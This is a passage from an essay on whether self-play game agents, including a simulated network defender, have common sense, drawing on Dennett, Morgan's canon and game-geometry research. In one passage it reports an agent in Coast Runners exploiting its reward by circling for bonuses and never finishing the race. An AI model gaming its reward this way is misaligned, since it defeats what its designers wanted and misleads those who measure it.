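One rival explanation is that the game leaves strong players few good moves to choose from. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, observes that a typical chess position allows very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones. Two players who have nothing in common except that they avoid bad moves, and who each pick at random among the same six reasonable ones, will agree about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if they pick at random among 20 legal moves.

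*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to whole strategies, picturing the strategies in a game as a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's strength, and the width at each level reflects how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in loops, as in rock-paper-scissors. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again at the peak. If this is right, players have less room for different styles as they improve beyond the middle.

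Czarnecki and colleagues proved that very long loops exist. Go, for example, has a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, because players can signal through their early moves which strategy they are using and then win or lose accordingly. These strategies are weak, and people are unlikely to play them.

The evidence that the top narrows towards the peak comes from experiments:

1. For games such as noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board, the researchers took standard search programs and varied how much they searched. They also varied the random seeds and added programs that tried to lose. This gave about 1,000 agents per game.
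2. They recorded how every agent did against every other.
3. They calculated an equilibrium for this table of results. The agents that the equilibrium uses with some probability formed the strongest cluster.
4. They removed that cluster and repeated the calculation on the remaining agents until none were left.

For example, suppose a game has rock, paper and scissors plus two weak strategies that lose to all three, one of which beats the other. Rock, paper and scissors form the first cluster, and each weak strategy forms a cluster of its own. In the real games, clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the weakest and strongest strategies. For StarCraft II, the researchers used strategies from AlphaStar's training instead of sampling their own, and found the same pattern.

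This makes it more plausible that strong players converge because of the game, but it doesn't show that they converge on human play. The method uses only the results of games, so it doesn't measure how differently two strategies play. The clusters also depend on which agents the researchers sampled. Even on the tiny Go board, the strongest cluster had several members. Different training runs of AlphaZero also led to different replies in the Ruy Lopez. And if the peak is well above human level, a policy may play less like people as it gets closer to the peak.

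The study also covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't apply to Hanabi or driving, where several conventions can work equally well. Some zero-sum games don't have this shape either. In Blotto, players divide their troops among several battlefields, and Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters kept growing with strength because better players have to mix more strategies. The network defender also spreads limited effort over several places without seeing where the attacks fall. Its game may therefore resemble Blotto more than chess, but checking this would require the same analysis.

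### Knowledge that came from the designer

The human knowledge may instead be in the design of the game or the neural network. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that the choice of neural network, built-in search and training on human games can all restrict an agent to stronger strategies from the start. In the computer-network study, Hammar and Stadler supplied both the scan action and the two-step choice of node and move, which is how a person might well break the problem down.

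Researchers can test this explanation by redesigning the interface while keeping the underlying problem the same. They could replace the scan with four actions that each reveal one defence value, or add several actions that do nothing. Hammar and Stadler had already trained a version without the two-step choice as a baseline, so checking whether it learned the same habits would take little extra work. Researchers could also change the reward so that the defender loses points for every fallen node, though this also changes the problem. If the defender then stops favouring the target, its apparent sense of priorities came largely from the original reward.

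A policy's achievement still has value when a designer helped, just as engineers learn from teachers and use tools that other people designed. But a habit that appears only with one particular set of actions is weak evidence that self-play leads to common sense.

### Common sense in the eye of the observer

The observer may also be reading common sense into the play. In the network game, one defensive move adds 1 to the fifth number attached to a node. Hammar and Stadler call this move "monitoring" and compare it to installing an intrusion detection system. That is a reasonable way to model security, but the label applies even when a defender picks the move at random.

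People also like explanations that sound human. Buckner describes a study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, who recorded people's reasons for their moves in the arcade game Frogger, then trained a system to attach such reasons to the moves of a game-playing network. They compared three versions of a robot: one gave these human-sounding reasons, one only announced its action, and one reported the network's numerical confidence. People liked the human-sounding reasons best, though these had no direct causal link to the network's decisions, and liked the confidence numbers least, which were probably the most accurate.

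A blind test could reveal whether judges are projecting common sense onto the play. If they find it about equally often in games by trained, scripted and random defenders, their impression comes from the descriptions or their own expectations.

### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same habit. For each one, the table gives a result that would favour it over the others.

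| Explanation | Test | Result that would favour it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The game has few good strategies | Search for strong strategies with several unrelated methods and several versions of the interface | Nearly all the strong strategies share the habit, and strategies without it lose |
| The designer supplied the knowledge | Retrain with different actions, observations or network design for the same problem | The habit disappears, but the policy wins just as often |
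| The observer is projecting | Count the habit under fixed rules and use judges who don't know who is playing | The counts are no higher than for a random player, or judges praise random play just as much |
| The policy has a general understanding | Change the situation without retraining | On its first attempts, the policy applies the principle in new cases and drops the habit where it no longer helps |

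The scan-or-guess calculation already supports the first explanation for the attackers' habit of scanning first. It is less clear which explanation fits the defenders' attempts to forecast attacks, because nobody has worked out how many good ways there are to forecast them.

### Morgan's canon and its critics

Researchers who study animal minds have long worried about projecting human thinking onto animals. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Morgan criticised people who saw a dog open a latched gate with its nose and assumed it understood the latch, when it might have learned by trial and error. Self-play is also a form of trial and error, so the canon seems to fit trained policies well.

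Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes four versions of the rule and objects to each:

- **Never explain animal behaviour by mental states.** This assumes that only people have such states, which is a question for experiments.
- **Accept the lower explanation unless there is evidence for the higher one.** If the evidence fits both equally well, it gives no reason to believe the lower one either.
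- **Don't accept the higher explanation while a lower one is available.** Scientists can hardly ever rule out every alternative, and this version guards against only one kind of mistake.
- **Remember how often researchers have credited animals with too much.** This is useful advice for students, but they should also hear about cases where researchers credited animals with too little.

Fitzpatrick proposes instead a rule he calls Evidentialism, which is to accept an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether those assume more sophisticated thinking or less. Under this rule, if a defender's moves fit both a learned routine and a general understanding, the question stays open. Saying that the defender is "just pattern matching" would also need evidence.

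Fitzpatrick also doubts that lower explanations are always simpler. When a chimpanzee and a person behave alike, it may be simpler to suppose that both inherited one sophisticated ability than that they evolved two different ones. This argument doesn't apply to a policy that started from random weights, because it shares no ancestor with people. The similarity has to come from the game, the training or the design.

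Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reject the usual view that Morgan's argument for his canon is fatally flawed. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, argues that people have often misread the canon as a blanket condemnation of mental explanations. On either reading of the canon, someone who claims that a policy has common sense should first test the scripted rule and the learned routine.

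### Psychological words for machines

Shevlin and Halina don't object to all psychological vocabulary in AI. "Memory" has its own technical meaning in computing, and "learning" is broad enough to cover machines. They urge more care with what they call rich psychological terms, such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", for three reasons:

- Scientists already disagree about when these terms apply to animals, so careless use leads to misunderstandings between fields.
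- Many of the terms imply something about a system's moral or intellectual status, which can mislead the public and lawmakers.
- A familiar word may hide what is new about a machine, which might be easier to describe with a new term.

"Common sense" isn't among their examples, but all three reasons apply to it. The term is also a compliment, so a security manager who hears that a defender has common sense will expect it to avoid silly mistakes in untested situations. Saying "it patches weak spots in this simulation" creates no such expectation. KataGo's handling of groups of stones is superhuman in ordinary positions but worse than an amateur's when the stones form a ring. Neither "understands groups" nor "doesn't understand groups" describes that well, so a new term might also be useful there.

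Shevlin and Halina point out that scientists still disagree about what abilities such as theory of mind consist of in adult humans. Even a complete description of a network's workings might therefore not settle whether a term like "theory of mind" applies to it.

### The case for attributing understanding

Dennett's view does not depend on the premise that similar behaviour has similar causes. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can trace its physical state, follow its program, or assume that it wants to win and work out the best move given the information it has. The last is the intentional stance, which may be the only practical way to predict a good chess program's moves.

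In *True Believers*, Dennett goes further and argues that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really is a believer. On his view, there is no further question about whether the behaviour has the right kind of cause. He also argues that a being who could predict people's movements by physics alone would still miss something real. A stockbroker could place the same order for shares through countless different finger movements and sounds, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures what these have in common.

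One objection is that a lectern could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. Dennett replies that this description predicts nothing we didn't already know. His reply suggests a test for the network defender. Suppose that the description "it wants to protect the target and knows where the weak spots are" predicts 70 per cent of its moves in new games. If the rule "it raises the lowest number" also predicts 70 per cent, the description adds nothing. If the rule predicts only 50 per cent, the description predicts some moves that the rule doesn't.

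Even then, the beliefs might have very little specific content. Dennett allows that a thermostat has a belief of sorts, but the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little ties its belief to heat. A belief becomes more definite as a system gains more ways to perceive and act on its surroundings. The network defender receives only numbers, and it would make the same moves if they described guards around a castle instead of computers. By Dennett's standard, then, it has little claim to understanding network security in particular.

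Successful prediction is also better evidence that a policy is rational than that it is human-like. Dennett says we could use the intentional stance on creatures from another planet without supposing that they share any peculiarly human outlook. A superhuman chess program may be easy to predict by assuming that it wants to win, yet play unlike any person. Dennett calls the rationality of a machine that can only play chess "pinched and artificial".

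### Denying understanding because the play looks strange

People can also make the opposite mistake and deny understanding because a strategy looks alien. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) finds that research on language models treats poor performance as evidence that a model lacks an ability, but doesn't treat good performance as evidence that it has one. It warns against trying to correct one bias with another. In games, experts have sometimes been wrong about unfamiliar strategies, as they were about TD-Gammon's openings.

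Critics have pointed to agents that exploit flaws in their rewards as proof that these agents lack common sense. In the racing game Coast Runners, for example, OpenAI's agent drove in tight circles to collect bonus items and never finished the race. Buckner replies that people exploit such flaws too. In Fallout 4, players spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling statues because each one earned them a few experience points. We conclude from this that the game is flawed rather than that the players misunderstood it.

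This is a good answer to the claim that an exploit proves an agent understands nothing, but it isn't evidence that the agent does understand. People who build statues usually know what the game is about and can go back to playing it, while the boat agent may know only how to circle. Buckner also explicitly leaves aside whether networks can transfer what they learn to very different tasks, which is the question that matters most for general common sense.

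It helps to check whether the strange behaviour makes the agent worse at what it was trained to do. AlphaGo's move 37 and the seekers' box surfing looked odd but helped to win, whereas KataGo's neglect of rings loses games, so it is a mistake even by the standard of its training.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The wording of a claim should match the test behind it. The rows below can't be ranked on a single scale, because a policy can use a human concept without its play looking human, or work well with people without playing like them.

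| Evidence | Strongest wording it supports |
| --- | --- |
| High win rate against the opponents it trained with | "Effective against these opponents" |
| Strong results across training runs, including against new opponents trained to beat it | "Effective in this game" |
| Experts or developers watched some games and recognised good practice | "Looked sensible to these observers" |
| In randomly chosen games, it follows practices that experts listed beforehand, more often than random and scripted players do | "Matches expert practice here" |
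| Its choices differ from those of a named group no more than the members' choices differ from each other, and a simple rule does worse | "Plays like this group in these situations" |
| Enough blind judges, shown enough clips, do close to no better than guessing | "Looks human to these judges" |
| It scores well with new human partners before they have had time to adapt | "Works well with these people" |
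| A probe finds a human concept in the network, and changing it changes the moves as predicted | "Uses something like this concept to choose moves" |
| On its first attempts, it applies one principle correctly in varied new situations, and a determined search finds few failures that people would avoid | "Understands this principle within the tested range" |
| The same policy does this for many principles in many unrelated settings, about as well as people under the same conditions | "Has general common sense" |
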